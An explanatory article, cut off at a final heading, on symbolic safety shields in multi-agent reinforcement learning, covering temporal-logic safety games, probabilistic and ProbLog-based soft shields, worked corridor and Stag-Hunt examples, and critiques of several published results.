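# Trade-offs of symbolic safety shields in multi-agent reinforcement learning

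## What is a symbolic safety shield, and what changes when several agents learn at once?

A symbolic safety shield is a layer of explicit rules between a learning agent and its environment. It removes, replaces or reweights the agent's actions so that they satisfy a specification, a formal statement of what must hold, usually written in temporal or probabilistic logic. Shields are part of safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep agents from doing damage while they learn by trial and error and after deployment. Computer scientists first designed shields for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs, and the first work on shields for learning agents appeared in 2018. Much of the basic theory concerns a single agent. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn, and whether an action is safe can depend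 on what another agent does at the same moment.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes, each a complete run of the task, to increase the expected total reward.

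The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates it with a delivery drone on a grid of cells. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that steers north from a certain cell reaches the cell above with probability p and hits a building to the northeast with probability 1 − p.

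Two learning algorithms recur in work on shields. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, and the agent favours the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. It relies on a critic, which estimates how good each state is.

Neither algorithm has a built-in way to recognize danger. An unaided learner learns not to steer north by hitting the building, perhaps many times, and even a trained policy is not guaranteed to avoid it.

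### What a shield does, and the alternatives

One way to make an agent safer is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. Another is constrained optimisation, in which the designer defines a separate cost and the algorithm maximises reward while trying to keep the expected cost under a limit. Both methods change what the agent learns to prefer, so it can still take harmful actions early in training, before it has learned to avoid them. If the penalty is too small relative to the reward, it may never learn to. A shield restricts the agent's actions directly, from the first episode, but it needs a model of the environment, or at least of the parts that affect safety. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

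A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it can give the agent a list of permitted actions, called an action mask, to pick from. PPO and deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) both have versions that accept such a mask. After the choice, the shield can inspect the action and replace it if it is unsafe. This correction works with almost any algorithm, but it can distort learning. Suppose the drone picks north, the shield substitutes west, and a good reward follows. Unless the programmer credits that reward to west, the agent learns that north leads to good rewards. The overview recommends crediting the substituted action, and also suggests that the shield choose a substitute close to the agent's original choice, or the next action on the agent's ranked list.

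The other distinction is between hard and soft shields. A hard shield blocks every action it judges unsafe, though that judgement may rest on probabilities. The overview describes one design in which an action counts as safe if, after taking it, the agent's lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps is no higher than a threshold. This shield still counts as hard because it blocks every action above the threshold, but the agent continues to run some risk.

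A soft shield lowers the probability of unsafe actions in proportion to their estimated risk. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and the shield rates one as safe with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. A hard shield with a threshold of 0.5 allows only the safer action. A soft shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety rating and rescales, so the agent takes the safer action 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Yang, Marra and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, justify the soft design on the grounds that shields that reject actions offer rigorous guarantees but are hard to combine with continuous learning methods. However, Chatterji and Acar (2024), who extend soft shields to several agents in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*,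 state that the soft design makes a policy safer in expectation but does not guarantee safety at each step.

A soft shield can be as strict as a hard one. When every safety rating is 0 or 1, the multiplication removes the unsafe actions entirely. Chatterji and Acar prove that, for any game, some shield written in ProbLog (a logic programming language in which facts hold with stated probabilities) makes the agent play one designated action every time. An agent under a probabilistic shield may therefore still have little choice of action.

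### Several agents in one environment

A stochastic game extends the Markov decision process to more than one agent. At every step, each agent draws an action from its own policy. Together these actions form the joint action, which determines the next state and each agent's reward.

The simplest way to train in such a game is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning or PPO, and treats the others as part of the environment. This requires no communication, but the "environment" now contains other learners. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and π₋ᵢ for their policies. The probability of the next state s′, as agent i experiences it, is then

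Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. The rules of the world, P, stay put. The policies π₋ᵢ change with every round of training, and so the left-hand side changes as well. An estimate that agent i formed a thousand episodes ago describes partners who no longer behave that way. The technical name is non-stationarity, and it undercuts the usual proofs that learning converges, which assume a fixed environment.

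Centralised training reduces the problem by giving the learning algorithm information that the agents will lack later, such as every agent's observations and actions. Each agent still acts on its own observations once training ends. A related measure is parameter sharing, where several agents use the same network weights for their policies, critics or both. Chatterji and Acar use independent Q-learning and independent PPO, with parameter sharing in some runs. They note that sharing tends to reduce the number of samples needed and help coordination, but may also make the agents behave alike.

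A shield with fixed rules does not add to the drift. According to the overview, an algorithm that converges in a Markov decision process also converges with a shield, provided the shield's interventions do not change over time, because the environment and shield together form another Markov decision process. But that argument applies to a single learner, and when several agents learn at once, the other agents' policies still change even if their shields are fixed.

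A shield's guarantee and its restrictiveness therefore depend on how the designer models the other agents. In one of the overview's demonstrations, a learning drone delivers packages on a grid shared with a second drone, which the designers assume is trying to cause a collision. The guarantee holds whatever the second drone does, so it would still hold if that drone were learning too. If the designers had instead assigned probabilities to the second drone's moves, the shield would have been less restrictive, but those probabilities would describe one policy at one time, and further training could make them false.

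### Why safety belongs to the joint action

Two robots are on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. Each can enter or wait. Of the four joint actions, only the one where both enter causes a collision. No list of safe actions for the first robot can express this, because whether entering is safe depends on what the second robot does at the same step.

A central shield, which sees and corrects the joint action of all agents, can allow exactly the three safe combinations. A local shield restricts one robot's actions without controlling the other's. If the first robot's local shield allows it to enter, the second robot's must forbid entering, which rules out the safe option of letting the second robot go first. The pair of local shields is therefore less permissive than the central shield, meaning that it allows less of the safe behaviour. If each local shield had to guarantee safety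 whatever the other robot did, both robots would wait for ever.

When both robots try to enter, the central shield has to hold one of them back, but the rule "no collisions" doesn't determine which. The shield also has to know what every agent sees and intends. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing multi-agent shields made strong assumptions about communication and full observability. Removing those assumptions is hard in principle as well as in practice because, according to the overview, most verification problems are undecidable in a distributed setting, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

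### Stag-Hunt and the problem of two equilibria

Collisions are one kind of joint failure. Another is for agents to settle into a pattern that harms nobody but leaves all of them worse off than they could be. Game theorists study it with Stag-Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With the payoffs that follow from Chatterji and Acar's reported results, the game looks like this for one player (it is the same for the other):

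| Own action | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | −1 |
| Hare | 3 | 2 |

The paper reports rewards of 5 for pairs that always play Stag and 2 for pairs that always play Hare. The other two entries in the payoff matrix are inferred from a third result, a mixture in which each player chooses Stag 60 per cent of the time and earns 2.6 on average. For Stag to be worth 2.6 against such a partner, 0.6 × 5 + 0.4x must equal 2.6, so the reward for a lone Stag, x, is −1. For Hare to be worth the same, 0.6y + 0.4 × 2 must equal 2.6, so the reward for Hare against Stag, y, is 3. These values fit the payoff ranking the paper requires of any Stag-Hunt, but they are uncertain because another version of the paper reports 4 for joint Stag play. A matrix with 4 for joint Stag, −1 for a lone Stag and 2 for Hare in all cases would produce the same 60 to 40 mixture, but with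 an average of 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. Stag-Hunt has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise, one where both play Stag and one where both play Hare. If both play Stag, a player who switches to Hare drops from 5 to 3. If both play Hare, a player who switches to Stag drops from 2 to −1. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses Stag 60% of the time and Hare 40% of the time, because both actions earn the same against that mixture. Stag-Hunt is a coordination game, meaning that it has several equilibria and the players share an interest in reaching the same one.

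Both agents prefer the Stag equilibrium, but learning can easily miss it. If the partner plays Stag with probability p, Stag earns 6p − 1 on average and Hare earns p + 2, so Stag is better only when p is above 0.6. If both agents start by choosing at random, p is 0.5, so Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 2.5. Each agent then has a reason to shift towards Hare, and each shift makes Stag worse for the other. The game also illustrates non-stationarity, since a fall in the partner's p from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the value of Stag from 3.8 to 0.8 even though the payoffs have not changed. Chatterji and Acar's unshielded PPO agents, playing 25 games per episode, do end up at Hare, which makes the game a natural place to try a shield that pushes agents towards Stag.

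### Two meanings of "safety"

Such a shield requires a broader notion of safety than avoiding crashes. In the drone examples, an unsafe state is a collision. Chatterji and Acar deliberately broaden the term. They define safe learning as finding an optimal policy while satisfying a set of formal specifications as far as possible. A specification may describe a social norm or an equilibrium the designer wants, even when no harm is at stake.

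Their simplest Stag-Hunt shield has one substantive rule, that Hare is unsafe. They score safety by the same rule, giving 1 for Stag and 0 for Hare, so a perfect safety score means the agents always hunted the stag. In the everyday sense, though, Hare is the safe choice, because its payoff is never below 2, while Stag risks a loss.

This usage is legitimate, and the logic works the same way in both cases, but a drop in violations means something different in each. Fewer violations of a collision rule mean fewer collisions, while fewer violations of a norm mean that agents did what the designer chose. Rewards or some other measure of behaviour are needed to judge whether that was good for the agents.

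### What a shield costs

Building a shield requires computing it from a specification and a model. For a shield in temporal logic, this computation happens once, before training, and the amount needed depends mainly on how many states the model has. The overview reports that the best current methods can handle billions of states after the designer removes features that do not affect safety, such as the drone's destination, but warns that real applications may need far more.

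Querying the shield takes computation at every step. If the build stage has already stored the safe actions for each state, a query can be little more than a lookup. By contrast, a ProbLog shield can consist of a few handwritten lines, so there is little to build, but the program has to recalculate probabilities as the policy and the state change. Chatterji and Acar name this as a limitation, noting that current methods for solving such programs quickly become computationally demanding as the state and action spaces grow.

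Training length is the number of episodes that agents need to reach a given level of performance. A shield can reduce it by steering agents away from failures that teach them nothing, or increase it by blocking states they would have learned from. Fewer episodes do not always mean less computing time. If a shield halves the number of episodes but makes each step ten times slower, a simulated experiment takes five times as long, if nothing else changes. On a physical robot, where movement takes up most of the time, the same shield could save time overall.

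These figures exclude the work of writing the rules. Chatterji and Acar also count this work as a limitation, because their safety rules depend on experts, take time to develop and may adapt poorly when the environment changes.

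## How does a temporal-logic shield work out which actions are safe?

A shield has to block actions that lead to trouble later as well as actions that cause it at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to start braking long before the edge because past a certain point no action will save it. Before training starts, the paper's method finds every state from which the agent can keep following the rule indefinitely. The shield then permits only the actions that keep the agent in those states.

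### From a rule to an automaton

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step, X p that it holds at the next step, and F p that it holds at some point. The method accepts only safety LTL, the part of the logic in which any sequence of events that breaks the rule begins with a bad prefix, a finite stretch after which the rule stays broken however the sequence continues. The rule can require a drone to reach its target within 30 minutes, because a drone that hasn't arrived by then has broken it, but it can't just require the drone to get there eventually, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet may still do so.

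The running example in the paper is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. A learning controller opens and closes the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. One of the rule's four clauses is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

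An algorithm then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per step. Its state records just enough of the past to detect a bad prefix. For the valve clause, the state records how recently the valve last switched. A step that completes a bad prefix sends the automaton into an error state.

The designer supplies a second automaton, called the abstraction, because the safety automaton contains no information about how water behaves. The abstraction describes how coarse labels of the real state, such as the water level, can change after each action. In the tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that it must include all behaviour that can happen, and may include some that never does. It needs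 no probabilities or rewards. The tank's abstraction leaves out the heater's energy consumption, which the controller is learning to reduce.

### Solving the safety game

Each pair of a safety-automaton state and an abstraction state is a position in a safety game. The two players are the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses any outcome that the abstraction permits. The system wins if play never reaches an error state of the safety automaton. The winning region W is the set of positions from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

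Write Post(s, a) for the set of positions that can follow action a in position s. The computation starts with W₀, all the positions where the rule is still intact, and repeats one step:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₖ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ }.

Each round drops the positions that have no action whose every successor stays in the set. The number of positions is finite, so at some point a round drops nothing, and what remains is W. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation in reverse, as a set of dangerous states that grows backwards from the unsafe ones, and gives its running time as linear in the size of the game graph. (Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first in each round, which changes the bookkeeping but not the idea.)

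The action mask follows directly:

Mask(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W }.

Inside W the mask always contains at least one action, so the shield never leaves the agent without a move.

The game for the water tank has 602 positions, most of them winning. Solving it gives the shield two limits that aren't written in the rule. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which the rule allows, but from 94 it could reach 100, which breaks the rule. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

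The mask can depend on the past as well as the present. Just after the valve closes, the mask excludes "open" at any water level, but may allow it again three seconds later. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner observes the shield's state along with the environment's. Otherwise, two situations with different masks could look identical to the learner.

Alshiekh and colleagues built the shield for the tank in less than a second on a desktop computer, and the shield for a robot on a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs in two seconds. These are very small problems, though, and the game grows quickly as the designer adds agents.

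### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose robots A and B share a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with A to the left of B. At each step, each robot can move one cell left or right, or stay. They collide if they enter the same cell or try to swap cells.

If a central shield controls both robots, the iteration ends after the first round. W₀ contains ten positions, one for each pair of cells with robot A on the left. Both robots can stay still in each of them, so the first round drops nothing and W = W₀. The mask still blocks actions that cause a collision. With robot A in cell 2 and robot B in cell 3, it blocks three of the nine joint actions: (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay). *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) forbids the same three in the LTL rule for its example, a six-cell corridor with two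 agents. Its abstraction records only the distance between the agents.

The shield must plan ahead when it controls only robot A. In this example, robot B is a fast transporter that, at each step, stays put or rolls one or two cells to the left, stopping if it reaches cell 1. Only robot A can enter the side bay next to cell 1, where it can wait safely for as long as necessary. The notation (1, 5) means that robot A is in cell 1 and robot B is in cell 5.

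The first round removes (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). In each of these, robot A's best move is one cell to the left, and robot B can still hit it by rolling two cells. Position (1, 2) stays because robot A can enter the bay. The second round removes (3, 5). Robot A can avoid an immediate collision there only by moving to cell 2, but if robot B rolls two cells, they end up in (2, 3), which the first round removed. The third round removes nothing.

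| Position (robot A, robot B) | Dropped in | Robot A's mask |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (1, 3) | never | enter the bay |
| (1, 4), (1, 5) | never | enter the bay, stay |
| (2, 4), (2, 5) | never | left |
| (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5) | round 1 | empty |
| (3, 5) | round 2 | empty |

In (1, 5), the shield forbids robot A to move right because that step could lead to (2, 3), which is a lost position. A filter that looked only one step ahead would allow the move, because robot A would be in cell 2 and robot B could come no closer than cell 3, so they could not collide on that step.

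Without the bay, all ten positions drop out within two rounds. The winning region is then empty, so no hard shield of this kind exists for robot A. In such cases, the overview recommends lowering the safety requirements if possible.

### What counts as minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks action a, then after a the environment can force a violation using only behaviour that the abstraction permits. The proof constructs a second environment in which every outcome permitted by the abstraction has a positive probability. Any violation of a safety rule happens within finitely many steps, so in this second environment there is some chance of a violation after a, whatever the learner does next. The observations so far don't rule out that this is the real environment, so the shield had to block a.

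This makes the shield as permissive as the abstraction allows, but it can still block safe actions. If robot B never rolls two cells at once, the corridor shield blocks safe moves because its abstraction includes that possibility. A coarse abstraction is easier to build and solve, but it leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from.

With several agents, minimal interference also means changing as few agents' actions as possible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require this of a central shield when it corrects an unsafe joint action. In their corridor example, a blue agent stays put while an orange agent beside it tries to move into the blue agent's cell. The shield changes only the orange agent's action, to "stay", and gives that agent a penalty of −1.

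As at the doorway, this criterion does not always determine which agent gives way. If the two agents stand side by side and move towards each other, the shield can turn either one back and let the other follow, changing only one action in both cases. The criterion also does not account for how much reward each agent loses, so a shield could satisfy it while always sending the same agent backwards.

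### Allowing a small amount of risk

A safety game treats rare and common events alike. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Markov decision process to calculate how likely a violation is. It does this by model checking, a family of algorithms that compute whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a specification.

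Let rₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps of state s. It is always 1 for a bad state. For any other state, r₀(s) = 0 and

rₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · rₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of a particular action is this sum for that action alone. The calculation resembles the safety game, except that it averages over successors, where the game demands that all of them be safe.

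The shield then needs a cut-off. The overview uses a fixed one, such as 5 per cent. Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. In an earlier version of their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), they define a δ-shield, which permits action a in state s when

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 the agent can take actions with up to twice the minimum risk. Some action always passes the test, which helps in states where every option is dangerous. However, if a state has a risk-free action, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries risk.

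Suppose that in the corridor, robot B stays put half the time, rolls one cell 40 per cent of the time and two cells 10 per cent of the time. If robot A moves right from (1, 5), the robots have a 10 per cent chance of landing in (2, 3), and from there a 10 per cent chance of colliding even if robot A retreats at once. The risk of the move is therefore 1 per cent. A fixed cut-off of 5 per cent permits the move, but a δ-shield blocks it because robot A could enter the bay at no risk.

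Neither kind of cut-off limits the risk over a whole run. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield may permit another risky action at the next step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. An agent that accepts a new 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. Jansen and colleagues also considered assuming the worst about later choices, but a shield built that way could leave the agent with no permitted action.

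Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both keep the total probability of a violation under a given bound and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the specification allows a bad outcome with probability 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states, whichever it is, meets the specification. To leave both such policies unchanged, the shield must permit the fatal action in both states, but then a third policy can take it in both and fail every time. The conflict arises because the specification covers all the branches together, and the shield observes only the one that happens.

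Heck and colleagues also construct shields that keep the total under the bound. These shields become more permissive as they process more records of past states and actions, but a permissive shield can require a very large number of them. The impossibility result does not affect the original safety-game shields, where the acceptable risk is zero.

### The guarantee holds only relative to the model

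All of these calculations use a model, and the main objection to shielding is that the real environment may differ from it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable because, if safety depends on the state of the environment, unsafe actions cannot be identified without some information about that environment.

Their construction stops providing protection once the environment departs from the abstraction. The safety game counts any such departure as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. A shield built exactly this way therefore permits every action after a departure. If the tank's inflow rose to 3 litres per second, the shield could stop intervening just as the tank was about to overflow. The overview recommends a fallback for states outside the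 winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. This is sensible, but there is no proof that the fallback will work.

The usual reply is that the designer needs to model only the part of the environment that affects safety, which is a good reply when safety depends on a few features. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The remaining dots affect the score but not the danger, so Jansen and colleagues dropped them from the model, reducing one maze from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to roughly 10¹². ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build a shield for a team of rescue robots, though the robots would still have to learn the details of the terrain.

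The reply is weaker when the danger comes from other agents, because the designer must then model their behaviour too. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting their moves in small mazes, grouped by the player's rough position relative to the ghost. That works only if the ghosts' behaviour stays fixed, which it doesn't when they are learning too. If the designer instead assumes the worst about them, this can quickly leave no safe states, as in the corridor without a bay.

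Even the safety-relevant part can be too large. For a 27×25 maze with four ghosts, Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, and the computation still took about six hours on a single processor core. Over 300 training episodes, the win rate was 0.00 both with and without the shield, although the shield raised the average score. They explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Their shortcut of calculating the danger from each ghost separately may also contribute, since the safest route away from one ghost can lead to another.

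The model also has to be connected to the real world. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent received only the screen images, but the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state. A physical submarine would have to estimate some of these from sensors. According to the overview, a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognizes an obstacle.

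### Software published in 2026

Until recently, using a shield also took a lot of programming. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe Tempest as the only tool they know of that builds shields for probabilistic environments. It ran mainly from the command line, and users had to write their own code to read its output into their training programs. They introduce TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments.

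To build a shield, the user supplies a model in PRISM (a language for describing probabilistic systems), a safety property and a risk threshold. In the paper's sample code, the property is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. A wrapper around the environment then applies the shield before or after the agent chooses an action. If no action meets the threshold, the masking wrapper permits only the least risky ones. The user also writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, which again raises the problem of connecting the model to the world.

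Writing the PRISM model is still the hardest part. For simple grid worlds, Pranger and Könighofer automate this with MiniGridSafe, an extension of the MiniGrid library that adds slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving characters. The extension generates the PRISM model from the environment's definition, so the two match by construction and no translation function is needed. This removes the risk of a wrong model only because the environment is a program.

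The paper demonstrates the workflow on two grids, averaging five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, and shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both kept the number of falls small but above zero. In the second, the agent has to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the threshold is 0. The paper states that its shields provably enforce the chosen threshold but, as with the other cut-offs, a threshold above 0 applies to each action separately, not to a whole run.

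Tempest can now also calculate reliable risk values for games with several players. The designer names the players whose actions the shield guards, and the calculation assumes that all the others work against them. Only one player moves in each state of these games, so a designer would have to rewrite simultaneous moves, like those of two robots at a doorway, as a sequence of turns. The software stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add more compact models and automatic translation for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments.

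## How does a probabilistic logic shield change what an agent does?

A ProbLog shield is a short program that uses a few sensor readings to rate each action available to the agent at the current step, then makes the agent more likely to choose the actions with better ratings. It needs much less than the shields in the last section, which require a model of how the environment can develop.

### Reading a shield line by line

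Suppose a robot must pass a pillar on the left or the right, and somebody may be standing on either side. The program below has the same form as a shield that Chatterji and Acar wrote for Stag-Hunt, with the two sides replacing the stag and the hare.

```
0.3::action(left);
0.7::action(right).
0.1::sensor(left).
0.8::sensor(right).
unsafe_next :- action(left), sensor(left).
unsafe_next :- action(right), sensor(right).
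safe_next :- \+unsafe_next.
```

The two action facts give the agent's policy, under which it goes left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. The semicolon makes them alternatives, so exactly one is true. The two sensor facts give the chance that somebody is standing on each side. They are independent, so both, one or neither may be true.

In the rules, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The next state is unsafe if the robot goes left and somebody is there, or if it goes right and somebody is there. The sign "\+" means "not", so the last line defines safety as the absence of every listed danger. Any danger the programmer forgot to list therefore counts as safe.

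The action and sensor probabilities change at every step, while the rules stay the same. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one neural network supplied the action probabilities, and a second, pretrained network could turn an image into sensor probabilities. Rules can also include probabilities, as in their driving example, where accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. If the sensor probability of an obstacle is 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

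ProbLog defines the answer through possible worlds, one for each combination of facts. The robot's program has eight worlds because there are two actions and two possibilities for each of the two sensors. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts, and the probability of safety is the sum of the probabilities of all worlds in which `safe_next` holds. In practice, the software compiles the program into a more compact form.

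### The reweighting rule

Write π(a) for the probability of action a under the agent's own policy, called the base policy, and p(a) for the action's safety rating, P(safe | s, a). The safety of the policy is its average rating:

P_π(safe | s) = Σ π(a) · p(a).

Going left has a rating of 0.9 and going right has a rating of 0.2, so the robot's policy safety is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The shielded policy π⁺ is then

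π⁺(a) = π(a) · p(a) / P_π(safe | s).

This is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance that the agent chose a given that the outcome is safe. For the robot, left rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and right falls from 0.7 to about 0.34. Policy safety rises from 0.41 to about 0.66 as well. (The match with the new probability of going left is a coincidence.)

Reweighting can never lower policy safety, and the proof takes two lines. Let E stand for an average over the base policy. The safety of the shielded policy is

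Σ π⁺(a) · p(a) = E[p²] / E[p],

and the gain over the base policy is

E[p²] / E[p] − E[p] = Var(p) / E[p],

where Var(p) is the variance of the ratings. A variance is never negative, so neither is the gain. Yang and colleagues prove the same thing with Jensen's inequality, which gives E[p²] ≥ E[p]². In the robot's case, the variance is 0.103, and dividing it by 0.41 gives the increase of 0.25.

The rule divides by zero when E[p] is 0, which happens when every action the policy might play is certain to be unsafe. The programmer has to supply a fallback for this case.

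### When reweighting changes nothing

The gain is zero when all the actions the policy plays have the same rating, because the variance is then zero. If somebody is standing on each side with probability 0.8, both actions have a rating of 0.2. The robot still goes left 30 per cent of the time and right 70 per cent, and its policy safety stays at 0.2. The shield also does not help a policy that always plays one dangerous action, because any safer action has probability zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the action's rating.

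This case contradicts part of Proposition 3.2 in Chatterji and Acar, which states that a team of shielded agents is at least as safe as its base policies, and strictly safer whenever any base policy violates its shield. The first part follows from the inequality above, but the second is false as stated. Chatterji and Acar count any policy with safety below 1 as a violation and assert that the shield then raises safety "by construction". However, the robot with two equally dangerous sides has a policy safety of 0.2, and the shield doesn't make it safer. The correct condition for strict improvement is that some agent, in some reachable state, plays at least two actions with different ratings. If all ratings are 0 or 1, any policy with safety strictly between 0 and 1 meets this condition, which may be why the claim looks obvious.

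As its formulas are printed, one of the paper's own shields can change the policy only during an agent's first 50 actions. The shield is meant to steer agents towards the mixed equilibrium of Stag-Hunt, with 60 per cent Stag and 40 per cent Hare. The sensor value for Stag is the absolute difference between 0.6 and the share of Stag in the agent's last 50 actions, and the value for Hare is the absolute difference between 0.4 and the share of Hare. Once 50 actions are on record, the two shares add up to 1, so the two values are always equal. For an agent that has played Stag 90 per cent of the time, both values are 0.3, both actions have a rating of 0.7, and the shield leaves the policy unchanged. Chatterji and Acar nonetheless report that agents with this shield came close to the intended mixture, so the software may differ from the printed formulas, or something other than reweighting may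 have produced the result.

### Safer at each step, riskier over a run

The inequality compares two policies in the same state, one step ahead, and does not cover where the chosen action leads. Suppose a robot at a junction picks a tunnel or a road with equal probability. Entering the tunnel has a safety rating of 1, but every action at the far end has a rating of 0.2. The road has a rating of 0.6 and no danger afterwards. Without a shield, the robot gets through safely 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40 per cent of the time. The shield raises the probability of choosing the tunnel to 0.625, which lowers the chance of a safe run to 35 per cent, even though the shield makes no single step less safe.

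The programmer can write rules that look several steps ahead, but these again require a model, and each query takes more computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the long-term risk from experience instead. The agent chooses among options, which are short routines such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". A critic estimates the safety of each option, defined as the product of the ratings of all its steps, averaged over the ways the option could play out. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the rating of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended. The shield then applies the same reweighting rule to options.

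Ascari and colleagues compared the option shield with the ordinary one-step shield on a simulated town of 23×23 cells, where the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it chooses. Averaged over ten training runs, the option shield reduced violations by 98 per cent with a critic trained in advance, and by 75 per cent with a critic that learned alongside the policy. The 75 per cent figure is more useful for an agent that has to learn in the real world, because training a critic in advance also takes experience, and collecting that experience may involve violations. On a larger map, the one-step agents never learned to reach the goal, so that comparison is uninformative. The researchers supplied the options by hand and gave the shield correct rules and noise-free sensors.

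### Training through the shield

When a shield rejects actions, the agent acts on the filtered policy, but a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO updates the unfiltered one. Yang and colleagues point out that, as a result, the agent can end up with a suboptimal policy even when the safety information is perfect.

Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG) updates the log-probabilities of the shielded policy, log π⁺, instead of those of the unshielded policy, log π. This works because the shield's output is a differentiable function of its inputs, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy network would change the shielded probabilities.

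However, training through the shield lets the network learn to compensate for it. Suppose that going right round the pillar earns much more reward than going left, and the base policy learns to go right with probability 0.976. The shielded policy then still goes right 90 per cent of the time. The inequality holds because the shield raises policy safety from 0.22 to 0.27, but both figures are lower than the untrained, unshielded robot's 0.41. A soft shield can't stop an agent from learning to favour a risky action unless the action's safety rating is zero. The guarantee compares the shielded policy with its own base policy, which training keeps changing, and not with an agent trained without a shield. Yang and colleagues note that such an agent would generally learn a different base policy.

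PLPG therefore adds a safety penalty to the objective:

−α · log P_π⁺(safe | s),

where α sets the penalty's weight. With α = 1, the penalty is 0 for a perfectly safe policy, 0.41 at a safety of 0.66 and 1.31 at a safety of 0.27. (The printed formula for the combined gradient gives this term the wrong sign for an objective to be maximised, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

### What Yang and colleagues measured

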